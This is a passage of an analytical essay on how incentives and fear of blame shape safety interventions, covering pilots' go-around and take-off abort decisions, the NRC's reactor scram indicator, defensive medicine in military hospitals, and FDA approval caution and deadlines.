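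They nevertheless say the decision to go around has the most power to reduce accidents. About 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing, and they cite an analysis that found going around could have prevented more than 80% of those, or about half of all accidents. That estimate relies on hindsight. Crews would have had to go around from every approach that looked equally bad at the time, and some of those go-arounds would have ended in accidents too. Slightly more than half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had flown a stable approach and became unstable only in the last moments. Estimates of the share of approach and landing accidents involving unstable approaches vary widely. The CAA cites an old figure of 66%, while *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, finds them a contributing factor in 26% of those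 between 2016 and 2020.

### Do incentives explain why crews continue?

The consultancy Presage Group surveyed 2,340 pilots for the project to find out why pilots continue unstable approaches. If a pilot had landed from one unstable approach and gone around from another in the past five years, Presage chose at random which kind of event the pilot would recall. The other pilots described the only kind they had experienced.

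Pilots believe that company penalties favour going around (aborting the landing). Between 43% and 50% of pilots in the various groups said that their company reprimands crews for landing from an unstable approach, while only 3% to 7% said that it does so for going around. If reprimands determined pilots' decisions, they would go around far more often than they do.

Company pressure also differed little between the two decisions. On a four-point scale of influence, pilots recalling a go-around rated it 1.27 and those recalling a landing rated it 1.25. Pilots who had landed reported slightly more pressure from colleagues (1.81 against 1.55) and from schedules (1.60 against 1.43). The two groups differed much more in how dangerous the approach had seemed. On a six-point scale, pilots who went around rated the risk from the instability 4.20, and those who landed rated it 2.36.

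The survey does not establish that pilots land because they misjudge the risk, although Blajev and Curtis read it roughly that way. Chance determined which event a pilot recalled, but not the original decision to land or go around. A pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. Some of the approaches that ended in landings were also less risky. Wind shear featured in 20% of the go-arounds and 13% of the landings, and a wet or otherwise contaminated runway in 12% of the go-arounds and 6% of the landings.

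Pilots may also continue because they think the rule is wrong. Many said that an aircraft needs to be on the right path only by about 800 feet, and that they can still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500. The official guidance was also somewhat inconsistent, requiring most approaches to be stable by 500 feet at the latest but letting pilots who were circling to reach a runway straighten up as low as 300. Still, every group of pilots agreed with company policy on average. Pilots who had landed were much less sure that they had made the right decision than pilots who had gone around (3.51 against 5.74 out of 6), although respondents may feel obliged to express regret in a safety survey.

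Whether someone speaks up also seems to matter. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled somebody prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who landed. Pilots who landed were also more likely to say that the cockpit hierarchy had inhibited them from calling for a go-around. Hierarchy creates a kind of incentive to stay quiet, even without any company policy, because a junior pilot who challenges a captain risks an unpleasant flight and perhaps a bad reputation.

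Incentives have less to do with how approaches become unstable in the first place. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method*, a study of 195 safety reports from one airline, points to problems with controlling speed, setting up the aircraft for landing and communicating with air traffic control. In the pilot survey, 35% to 44% of each group mentioned a late clearance or poor directions from controllers.

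### What happens after an unstable landing

Usually nothing happens to pilots who break the rule, and this may be where incentives matter most. A Flight Safety Foundation article on the project describes pilots as having "no disincentive" to break it, in the sense that they get no feedback, good or bad. The threat of a reprimand has little effect if nobody looks for the offence. In the formula for a self-interested decision-maker, the penalty *m* may be substantial, but the chance *r* of incurring it is close to zero.

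The survey of managers supports this. Only 32% of the 128 managers said they knew how often crews across the industry obey the rule, and those who offered an estimate put it at 20% on average, about seven times the true figure. Nearly all their airlines analysed flight recordings, but the managers who reported a compliance rate from those recordings gave an average of 44%. Many of the monitoring programmes flag an approach only if it exceeds two or more limits, although the rule requires a go-around after one. More than a third of managers said they do not debrief every crew that breaks the rule. The managers most worried about crews breaking the rule were more likely to say they could recommend changes but not make them.

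But hardly any managers took part. The survey website had 880 visitors, and only 164 finished the questionnaire. Blajev and Curtis suspect that those who did were more concerned about the problem than their colleagues, in which case the situation is worse than the survey suggests.

Comparing airlines could show whether follow-up by managers changes what pilots do. A couple of airlines told the project privately that their crews obey the rule nearly every time. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found large differences between American airlines, but could not say whether training, culture or something else explained them.

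### Do no-fault policies help?

Under a no-fault policy, an airline promises not to punish pilots for going around. Blajev and Curtis recommend that every airline adopt one, and the CAA wants training to assure crews that a go-around "will be supported and never penalised". Neither source compares pilots' behaviour before and after such a promise.

The survey suggests that a no-fault policy alone would not change much, because few pilots expect a reprimand for going around. The expected penalty for a needless intervention, *aq*, is therefore already low. On average, even pilots who had landed from an unstable approach were confident that their company would have supported a go-around. The policy might still help at an airline where managers complain about fuel and delays, or reassure a nervous first officer.

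Another of the project's recommendations seems more promising. Managers would look into every landing from an unstable approach, without punishing anyone, and set targets for how often crews should go around. These landings would at least no longer pass without comment. But a target for go-arounds alone could lead crews to go around needlessly, so airlines would also need to track how many go-arounds go wrong, as the project separately recommends.

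Automatic warnings would instead improve the information pilots act on, whatever pilots think of the penalties. A system that announces that the approach is unstable spares the junior pilot from having to say so and leaves less room for wishful thinking. Blajev and Curtis think such warnings could be the single most effective change.

### Stopping a take-off too late

On take-off, the rule reverses at a speed called V1, which the crew knows before each departure. Up to V1, the pilots should still be able to stop on the runway. Above it, they should continue even if an engine fails, unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly, because a late abort can itself cause an accident.

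Pilots reject about one take-off in 1,800, and nearly 90% of those rejections happen below 100 knots, when stopping is easy. These figures come from *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. The study covers 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which pilots began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft failed to stop on the runway.

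In 1993 the American authorities and the industry published a training aid to discourage late aborts. Van Es judged 51% of the aborts before then to be wrong, and 44% of those afterwards. The improvement may be illusory, because the share he could not classify rose from 16% to 24%. His percentages imply 32 wrong aborts out of 63 before the aid and 32 out of 72 after it. Excluding the unclassified cases, the wrong share was 60% before and 58% after.

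Late aborts that ended badly became about 25% less common per take-off. Van Es does not attribute this to the training aid, since engines and tyres had also become more reliable and newer aircraft suppress minor warnings during take-off, giving pilots fewer reasons to stop.

"Wrong" here means wrong in hindsight, as van Es acknowledges. Most of the pilots thought they were doing the right thing. At Frankfurt, one captain heard a loud bang, felt worse vibration than he had ever known in an aircraft, and concluded that it could not fly safely. A tyre had burst, and pieces of it had gone through the casing around the engine's fan. The captain had to guess whether the aircraft would fly, and investigators established only afterwards that it would have.

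Van Es included only accidents and serious incidents, so late aborts that ended safely on a long runway will mostly be missing, and those may have been either needless or good decisions. The sample also leaves out every take-off that the pilots continued when they should have stopped. So the 51% and 44% are shares of the late aborts that ended badly, and don't measure whether pilots in general stop too often.

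Part of the problem comes from time pressure rather than incentives. An aircraft near V1 gains 3 to 6 knots every second, so a pilot who takes three seconds to react is going 9 to 18 knots faster by the time he brakes. In 17% of the earlier cases and 11% of the later ones, the pilots had decided to stop before V1 but began braking after it. In a 1970 Qantas simulator study, an engine failed without warning just before V1, and in 35% of cases the pilot took at least two seconds to react to the first call.

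Training also matters, because simulator sessions mostly rehearse engine failures, for which pilots have clear instruments and a simple rule. But 82% of the late aborts after 1993 had other causes, such as burst tyres or wrongly set controls, and pilots have little guidance on when those make an aircraft unsafe to fly.

Pilots often continue a landing when the rule requires them to abort, and a few abort a take-off when the rule requires them to continue. A bias towards keeping to the schedule would explain the landings but not the late aborts. In both situations the pilots choose the option that gets or keeps the aircraft on the ground, perhaps because this feels safer, but two such different samples are weak evidence of a common cause.

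Van Es suggests introducing unannounced failures into pilots' regular simulator training and recording how the pilots react. This would avoid selecting only bad outcomes, because instructors would know in advance which take-offs should be aborted and could count both needless aborts and failures to abort.

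## What happens when reactor shutdowns are counted or penalised?

Airlines seldom follow up a landing that should have been a go-around, while the US nuclear regulator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns and increases its oversight of plants that have too many. The count is meant to show how often things go wrong at a plant, but it could also give operators a reason to hesitate before shutting down a reactor.

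The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a scram, also called a reactor trip, as the sudden shutting down of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of control rods, which stop the chain reaction. A protection system can scram the reactor automatically, or an operator can do it by hand. A manual scram is an intervention, and an operator can make one needlessly or fail to make one when it is needed. A needless scram loses electricity and strains the crew and the safety equipment, which very occasionally starts something worse. Failing to scram when necessary could damage the core.

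### How the count works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its present indicator since April 2000. For the previous four quarters, it takes the number of unplanned scrams, manual and automatic together, and the number of hours in which the reactor was critical, meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction. The indicator is

scrams × 7,000 / critical hours.

A reactor that runs 80% of the time is critical for about 7,000 hours a year, so the result is roughly the number of scrams per year. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them. The third column below applies the thresholds to a reactor with 8,000 critical hours.

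| Colour | Indicator | Scrams in the year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | 0 to 3 | No extra oversight |
| White | Above 3 | 4 to 6 | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| Yellow | Above 6 | 7 to 28 | The NRC takes specific required actions |
| Red | Above 25 | 29 or more | The NRC regards the loss of safety margin as unacceptable |

The NRC set the first threshold so that about 95% of plants would have been rated green on their past records. It used risk models to set the other two at the scram rates that would add 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of core damage.

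For this reactor, the first three scrams have no effect and the fourth changes the plant's rating to white. American plants had 92 scrams in 2000, a little under one per reactor. If scrams were distributed randomly among reactors, about one reactor in twenty would have had exactly three in a year, and the crews of those reactors would have had the most to lose from another.

Even then, hesitating would help the plant's record only if the reactor might avoid a scram altogether, because automatic and manual scrams count equally. If there is a 70% chance that the protection system will scram the reactor anyway, waiting avoids 0.3 of a scram on average, and if the system is certain to do so, waiting avoids none. The temptation to wait is therefore greatest when the automatic system may not react to a fault, which is also when the plant most depends on the operator's judgement.

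### Warnings from the 1980s

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety organisation, had been worrying about this since at least 1985, when its president, Zack Pate, wrote to the NRC that the industry could not afford to have any operator worry about starting a scram he thought was warranted. INPO itself tracked automatic scrams and encouraged companies to set targets for reducing them. By its figures, the number per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988. But it did not publish counts of manual scrams, and it wanted the regulator to stop publishing them.

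By 1989 Pate had some evidence, which Taylor (1989) passed on to the commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. INPO had reviewed 61 of the NRC's recent plant assessments and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams, often stating or implying that the plant should have fewer. Pate also reported several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to scram a reactor by hand. He conceded that these delays "cannot be directly attributed to NRC pressure on operators".

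His best example concerned maintenance. An NRC regional office had pressed a plant to reduce its backlog of repair orders, and plant staff became reluctant to file new ones. When INPO's inspectors visited, an exceptionally large share of the defects they found were missing from the plant's repair system. This is only INPO's account, and INPO was arguing a case, but it describes people hiding faults to improve a number, which no one had shown for scrams.

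James Taylor, then the acting head of the NRC's staff, replied that the examples did not show widespread misuse of the indicators. He still planned to issue clearer guidance, because so many people used the indicators and could misread them.

### The dispute of 2000

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, revived the argument on 13 March 2000, less than three weeks before the NRC was due to introduce its colour-coded system. It asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of the new indicator so that operators would have no reason to avoid them.

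The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) shows that the commissioners were not pleased. Chairman Meserve noted that NEI's representative had said nothing about the matter at a public meeting a few days earlier. When Commissioner Merrifield had asked about manual scrams a year before, the NRC's staff, NEI and a public interest group all agreed that manual and automatic scrams are equally significant for risk, and none expected side effects. Merrifield had since asked many plant managers and heard no concerns, so NEI's letter surprised him. The commissioners started the system on 2 April with manual scrams included and told the staff to review the question quickly.

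The concern was older than they thought, since INPO had asked the NRC in 1988 to drop manual scrams from a draft report. Pate also kept raising it. The NRC's *Use of Manual Scrams as Part of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2008) lists a joint letter of May 2000 from NEI, INPO and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which Pate now represented.

The industry also stood to gain from the change. Meeting papers in *Reactor Oversight Process Initial Implementation Public Meeting* (Spector, 2000) report 178 scrams at power in 1998 and 1999, 67 of them manual. Leaving out the manual scrams would have cut the count by 38% without making any plant safer. It would also have given operators an incentive to scram too often, because an operator who saw an automatic scram coming could have kept it out of the count by shutting the reactor down manually first. Some of those manual scrams would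 have been unnecessary.

### What the pilot could show

The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) describes a different measure, which the industry then proposed and the NRC agreed to try out. Instead of scrams, plants would count unplanned shutdowns in response to abnormal conditions, whatever method was used. A shutdown would count if the reactor went from critical to shut down within 15 minutes after the crew or the protection system began to stop the reaction. An April draft had allowed 30 minutes after somebody identified the problem.

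This would probably not have reassured a nervous operator, because a manual scram takes far less than 15 minutes and so would still have counted, under another name. The time limit might even have tempted crews to shut down more slowly, since a shutdown that took 16 minutes would not have counted.

The trial began in October 2000 and lasted six months, with 21 reactors taking part. According to NRC (2002), the old and new measures counted the same eight scrams. Because eight is a small number, the staff also went through the reports of all 92 scrams in 2000 and judged that the new measure would probably have missed 13 of them. A simple clarification of the rules would have been enough for it to count six of these. The working group of NRC and industry managers tried but failed to write one for the other seven.

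The NRC concluded that the replacement would not reduce the risk of perverse effects and would probably increase it, so it kept the old indicator. That was reasonable on the evidence it had, because the new measure provided less information and did not resolve the original concern.

But the trial compared two ways of keeping a record, and could not have shown whether either one changes what operators do. The 21 reactors stayed under the old indicator throughout, so their crews had the same reason to hesitate as before. The industry feared that the indicator would make operators hesitate, but neither side had observed this, and the NRC did not show that operators ignore the indicator. The NRC's finding was about the proposed remedy and left open whether the problem existed.

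### Payments for staying online

The NRC had itself warned nine years earlier about badly designed incentives set by state commissions. These commissions regulate the prices that many American power companies charge, and some had begun to reward or penalise companies for the output of their nuclear plants. They usually measured output by capacity factor, which is a plant's actual output as a share of what it could produce by running at full power all the time. In *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991), a policy statement, the NRC objected to the schemes' sharp cut-offs and short measuring periods.

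With a sharp cut-off, a company that narrowly misses its target has to bear much or all of the cost of replacement electricity. In a hypothetical case, a plant must run through the last two days of the year to reach its target, but it has developed a fault. Stopping for those two days to repair it would lose the company $1 million in sales. If the plant keeps running and breaks down, the company loses $100 million and also misses the target.

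| Scheme | Probability of breakdown above which stopping pays |
|---|---|
| No scheme | 1% |
| $0.5 million for each day short of the target | 2% |
| $20 million for missing the target by any amount | 17.5% |

The flat penalty makes the company run risks more than ten times as high as it otherwise would, but only near the cut-off. Once the target is out of reach, further stops add no further penalty, so the company's threshold falls back to 1%. A plant could therefore be careful for most of the year but reckless in the last week of December.

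A shutdown lowers a reactor's capacity factor more when the factor is measured over a shorter period. Two days offline take 2.2 percentage points off the figure for a 90-day quarter, but only 0.2 points off a three-year average. A company that postpones a repair to meet this quarter's target may also escape the consequences if the breakdown comes next quarter. With an average over several years, the breakdown would lower the same figure the company was trying to protect, so the company has a reason to do the repair. The NRC therefore suggested rolling averages over three or four years, with no reward or penalty within a fairly broad band around the target. It also thought that states might let companies save credit from good years to offset bad ones.

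The NRC was mainly concerned that companies would rush work, delay a shutdown for maintenance or restart too early. Managers have more say in these decisions than in a scram, and more time to check how far the plant is from its target, so the target probably puts more pressure on these decisions.

Of the 37 organisations and individuals that commented on the draft, 14 were state commissions. Most of these said that sensible schemes do no harm, and many said they used none of the features that worried the NRC. New York had a sliding scale. North Carolina used long-term averages and did not automatically penalise a company that could show it had run its plant prudently. California had a 28-year agreement for the Diablo Canyon plant that made the owner bear the risk of equipment failures and long outages, which gave it a strong reason to maintain the equipment. The states were defending their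 own schemes, but the NRC also believed that existing schemes had little effect on safety. It based its warning on reasoning about incentives, not on cases of plants that had run when they should have stopped.

The scram indicator that the NRC adopted in 2000 has some of the features the agency had criticised, including sharp thresholds and a look-back period of only a year. But it also follows what the NRC had recommended to the states. The green band is wide enough that most plants can have a scram or two without any consequence, and a plant that moves into the white band faces extra scrutiny rather than a financial penalty.

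### What one number hides

The indicator has a more basic weakness as a guide to operators' decisions. Its official purpose is to measure how often events occur that could lead to an accident, and for that it makes sense to add manual and automatic scrams together. But the total depends on how many serious faults a plant has, how many of them lead to a scram, and how many scrams happen without good reason. Four imaginary reactors, each with 7,000 critical hours, show what can happen:

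| Reactor | Faults that needed a scram | Needed scrams made | Needless scrams | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable equipment, good crew | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (green) |
| Reliable equipment, jumpy crew | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 (white) |
| Poor equipment, good crew | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 (white) |
| Poor equipment, hesitant crew | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 (green) |

The last of the four reactors is the most dangerous, and it is rated green because its crew failed to scram it when they should have. The two white reactors need quite different remedies, but the number of scrams doesn't show which reactor needs which.

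Sorting scrams by cause helps only partly. Of the 178 scrams in 1998 and 1999, 120 began outside the reactor's own systems, mostly in the turbines, feedwater supply and electrical equipment. Another 22 came from the protection system's logic and 11 from instruments that measure water levels. Some of those 33 may have been false alarms, but a list of causes can't show which. Commissioner Diaz argued in 2000 that the NRC should concentrate on what led an operator to scram, not just how often it happened. To do that, an inspector has to read the report of each event and ask what the crew knew at the time.

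Since 2007 the NRC has used a second indicator that counts only scrams with complications, such as a loss of feedwater or of power to emergency equipment. A plant is rated white if it has more than one of these in four quarters. When the NRC checked events from 2003 to 2006, the indicator identified every scram that the agency had separately judged significant and had enough information to classify.

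In April 2026, NEI proposed abolishing this indicator. Riti (2026) argues in NEI's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that the main indicator already includes these scrams and that NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram anyway. The definition also causes confusion, and prompted four of the eight questions about indicators that plants had submitted since 2022. Riti objects to duplication and paperwork, and mentions operators' hesitation only as part of the history. If inspectors do examine every scram, little information would be lost, but the remaining public number would count a routine trip and a dangerous one the same.

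Counting manual and automatic scrams separately could reveal some hesitation by operators. Better maintenance should make both kinds rarer, but if operators start waiting too long, manual scrams should fall while automatic ones rise, because the protection system will catch some of the faults that the operators let run. A change in the mix of faults could produce the same pattern, so it would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove hesitation. Separate counts would also miss cases where an operator should have scrammed the reactor but neither the operator nor the protection system did. To find those, someone would have to search plant recordings for faults that called for a scram and time the crew's response.

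## Does fear of blame make doctors and regulators too cautious?

The scram count began to apply to all American reactors at once, so nobody could compare operators who had to worry about it with operators who didn't. Researchers can make this kind of comparison for doctors in American military hospitals, where some patients can sue for malpractice and others can't.

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Patients may well sue over a missed cancer, but they rarely sue over an unnecessary scan. A self-interested doctor would therefore be expected to scan some patients whose chance of illness is too low to justify it once everyone's interests are counted.

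### Patients who cannot sue

Since 1950, the Supreme Court has barred active-duty members of the US armed forces from suing over treatment by military doctors on a base. *The Feres Doctrine, Part II* (2025) describes the case of Ryan Carter, an Air National Guard technician who was left paralysed by surgical mistakes at a military hospital in 2018. The court refused to hear his appeal in February 2025. Congress has set up a compensation scheme for injured service members, but it gives them no right to sue, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* explains.

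Active-duty service members cannot sue over their treatment at a military hospital, but their families and retired members treated at the same hospital can. Anyone in the military health scheme can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how much care doctors provide because they fear lawsuits. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the working paper, the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and the analysis focused on hospital inpatients.

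Comparing soldiers in military hospitals with soldiers in civilian ones would not be enough, because military hospitals might treat everybody less intensively. Frakes and Gruber therefore subtracted the gap between the two kinds of hospital for patients who can sue in either. Invented figures for the average cost of a stay show how this works:

| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
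| **Active-duty patients** | $9,000 (cannot sue) | $10,000 (can sue) | $1,000 |
| **Families and retired members** | $9,500 (can sue) | $10,000 (can sue) | $500 |

Half of the soldiers' gap also appears among patients who can always sue, so that half must come from some other difference between the hospitals. The other half, $500 or 5% of the cost of a civilian stay, is the estimated effect of immunity from lawsuits.

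The estimate would be wrong if military hospitals treated soldiers differently for some other reason, or if doctors sent the sicker soldiers to civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber made a second comparison that helps with this, using several base hospitals that closed during those years. Soldiers who lived nearby then had to go to civilian hospitals, however sick they were. Both methods found that patients received roughly 5% less inpatient care when they could not sue, about the same as in the invented example. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower.

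LaPointe reports in *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%* that immunity made more difference in states that don't cap damages for pain and suffering and other non-economic harm. Doctors in those states have more to lose from a lawsuit, so this pattern also fits fear of lawsuits.

The comparison may understate defensive medicine. A military doctor who treats both soldiers and their spouses probably doesn't keep two entirely separate sets of habits, and any caution she carries over to the soldiers would shrink the measured gap. However, military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary. Doctors who are paid for each test have a financial reason to order it as well as a legal one, and nobody knows how the two would combine.

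### Were the extra tests wasted?

Frakes and Gruber looked at deaths and hospital readmissions and found no measurable harm to the patients who could not sue. If the extra care given to patients who could sue had no benefit, it was over-intervention.

But a small health benefit from the extra care would be very hard to detect. Suppose a stay costs $10,000, so the 5% saving from immunity is $500, and preventing a death is worth $10 million. One extra death in every 20,000 stays would then cancel the saving. If one patient in 500 dies anyway, and each group has half a million stays, chance alone would typically produce a gap in death rates between the groups nearly twice that large. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most, so a test they can safely skip might matter more to an older patient. NBER's summary says the results on health are not conclusive, and the published paper calls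 even the effect on spending "suggestive".

The study is still much better evidence than asking doctors why they order tests. Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 889 Israeli specialists for *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, and 60% said they practised defensive medicine. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of Turkish emergency doctors, cites a worldwide estimate of about three-quarters.

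These figures are compatible with a 5% effect, because surveys of this kind count doctors rather than scans, and a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a month can truthfully answer yes. Doctors may also be wrong about their own motives. A scan can both reassure a worried patient and protect the doctor, and a doctor who resents lawyers may blame them for scans she would have ordered anyway. Frakes and Gruber didn't have to rely on doctors' accounts of their motives, because they could observe what happened when there was no threat of a lawsuit.

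Frakes and Gruber's result also narrows an old dispute about how much defensive medicine adds to health spending. LaPointe notes that Tom Price, a former US health secretary, had attributed as much as 26% of health spending to defensive medicine, while the Congressional Budget Office projected in 2009 that a package of liability reforms would save only 0.3%. However, the budget office estimated the effect of limited reforms, whereas Frakes and Gruber estimated the effect of removing lawsuits altogether.

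Doctors can also keep ordering defensive tests after the lawsuits stop if they have come to regard those tests as normal care. Frakes and Gruber favour protecting doctors who follow official guidelines from lawsuits, but they warn that guidelines based on current practice would include the defensive tests. Doctors who now order fewer tests than average might then order more.

### Victims nobody can name

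A drug regulator intervenes by refusing or delaying a drug. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, medical records show which victims took it and when. Their families can find each other, hire lawyers and talk to journalists. Patients also die when the FDA delays a good drug, but they die of the disease they already had, so their deaths are harder to link to the delay.

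Suppose 100,000 people a year catch a disease that kills 10% of them, and a new drug would reduce that to 9%. Delaying the drug by a year would lead to 1,000 more deaths. But 9,000 of the 10,000 patients who die that year would have died even with the drug, so no family can tell whether the delay killed their relative. Now suppose the FDA approves a different drug that fatally damages the livers of 100 people who would otherwise have been well. Doctors could trace most of those deaths to the drug, and a congressional committee could ask who approved it. An official would therefore be in far more trouble for approving the harmful drug than for delaying the useful one, even though the delay kills ten times as many people.

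The classic example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it while pregnant. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who kept it off the American market, received a medal from President Kennedy in 1962. The disaster had happened in other countries, so Americans could see what she had prevented. Few reviewers, if any, seem to have become famous for approving a good drug a year early.

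Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call this law a second and worse tragedy. They argue that it would have done little to prevent the first, because thalidomide's problem was safety. They also argue that for six decades people have died because the law led companies to develop fewer good drugs. Nobody can identify the people those drugs would have saved, so the argument depends on estimates.

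### Did the 1962 law stop too many drugs?

The best-known estimate comes from Peltzman (1973), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a substance that no company had sold before, fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman attributed a marked reduction in innovation to the cost of complying with the law. He then estimated what patients had lost from the effective drugs that never appeared, using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay. He found that these losses greatly exceeded the money the law had saved people from spending on useless drugs, and that the net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

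*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) is a comment on the study, published in the same journal. The study is open to several objections. Companies may have been running out of easy discoveries by 1962, and thalidomide would have made doctors and manufacturers warier of new drugs even without a new law. If the law caused only half of the fall, Peltzman's estimate of the losses is about twice what it should be. Consumer surplus is also an awkward measure here, because Congress acted on the belief that advertising had misled people about what drugs could do, and what a misled patient would pay for a drug doesn't measure how much good it would do him. Peltzman partly answered this objection by supplementing his calculation with experts' evaluations of drugs.

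The argument gained little support in Washington. An essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the policy community's reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly". *Peltzman Revisited* examines more recent cases and concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Now that we know the vaccines worked, a longer delay looks worse than it could have looked beforehand. The pandemic was also unusual because newspapers printed the number of deaths every day, so people could see the harm that waiting would do. Regulators would have hurried whether they feared blame or cared only about saving lives, so we can't tell from this episode which motive drove them.

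Peltzman's study is also weak evidence about officials' fear of blame. If he was right, the law led the FDA to intervene too often. But Congress wrote the law, and an FDA reviewer who refuses a drug because its maker hasn't shown that it works may be following the law rather than avoiding blame.

### What deadlines changed

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained mostly about how long it took to approve drugs, not about the drugs it refused. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. The deadlines were six months for the most important drugs and, from 1997, ten months for most others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

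Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that anyone can see when an agency has missed a deadline, and that Congress can quickly punish the agency by cutting its resources. The harm from a poor decision appears only later, if at all, and is hard to measure.

Suppose an official expects a penalty of 6 for approving a harmful drug, but only 0.1 for delaying any drug for any reason. By the private formula, she delays whenever the risk of harm is above 0.1/6, or 1.7%. If missing a deadline is sure to bring a penalty of 1, she delays past it only when the risk is above 17%. Once the deadline has passed, she has already incurred that penalty, so another month's delay again adds only 0.1 and her threshold falls back to 1.7%. We should therefore expect officials to make many decisions just before the deadline, including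 some they would rather have thought about for longer.

Carpenter and colleagues did find that decisions piled up just before the deadlines. Whether those decisions were worse has been the subject of a long quarrel. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to cause serious trouble later. They counted a drug if the FDA withdrew it for safety reasons or gave it a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a drug's label. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and they published a correction a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures:

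| | Original study | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved just before a deadline | 14% had serious safety problems | 15% (of 88 drugs) |
| Other drugs | 3% | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had also missed "a whole bunch". The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The gap of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but reclassifying a few drugs could still change the result.

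The more serious problem is that drugs approved near a deadline may have already been more worrying. Reviewers can approve a clearly good drug early, while a doubtful one takes them until the last week. If this were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should be at least as dangerous, since they presumably raised the most doubts. But according to KFF Health News, drugs approved just before a deadline did worse than those the FDA had given more time and scrutiny.

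The FDA first responded that the deadlines were only guidelines and that managers had permission to miss them. That is a weak defence, because an agency can permit missed deadlines and still dislike them. In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues studied a longer period with more measures of harm, and again found more safety problems after last-minute approvals. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made the agency's better argument in reply. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they wrote that this second study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data and more controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he was defending his employer, but Carpenter and colleagues were also defending their earlier work. It seems fairly well established that deadlines changed when the FDA made its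 decisions, but much less well established that they made those decisions worse.

The theory also doesn't explain why a deadline would favour approval, since the FDA can meet it by refusing the drug. Last-minute decisions would lean towards approval only if a refusal also had consequences for the FDA. It probably does, because the applicant is a company with a great deal of money at stake and sick people may be waiting. Carpenter and colleagues name drug companies and organised patients as the groups that Congress meant the deadlines to help. Once patients organise, the victims of delay can be identified, so the usual reason for expecting the FDA to be too cautious no longer holds for their disease.

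Even if the deadlines caused the whole 10-point gap, they may have been worth having. The gap amounts to about nine additional drugs with serious problems over 13 years, while patients got the good drugs many months sooner. The extra reviewers, paid for by the companies' fees, also helped speed things up.

### The best standard for each disease

An official may also be too cautious about one drug and too lenient about another because she applies the same rule to both. Before approving a drug, the FDA generally wants a trial result that would occur no more than 2.5% of the time if the drug didn't work. Raising that limit would let through more drugs that don't work, but it would also block fewer that do.

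In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how high a chance of approving an ineffective drug the FDA should accept for each disease to do the least harm. They used data on illness and death from each disease in the United States to estimate the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, the working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best limit at 27.9%, more than eleven times the usual 2.5%. Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment, so patients lose much more if the FDA rejects an effective drug than if they take a useless one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best limit was below 2.5%.

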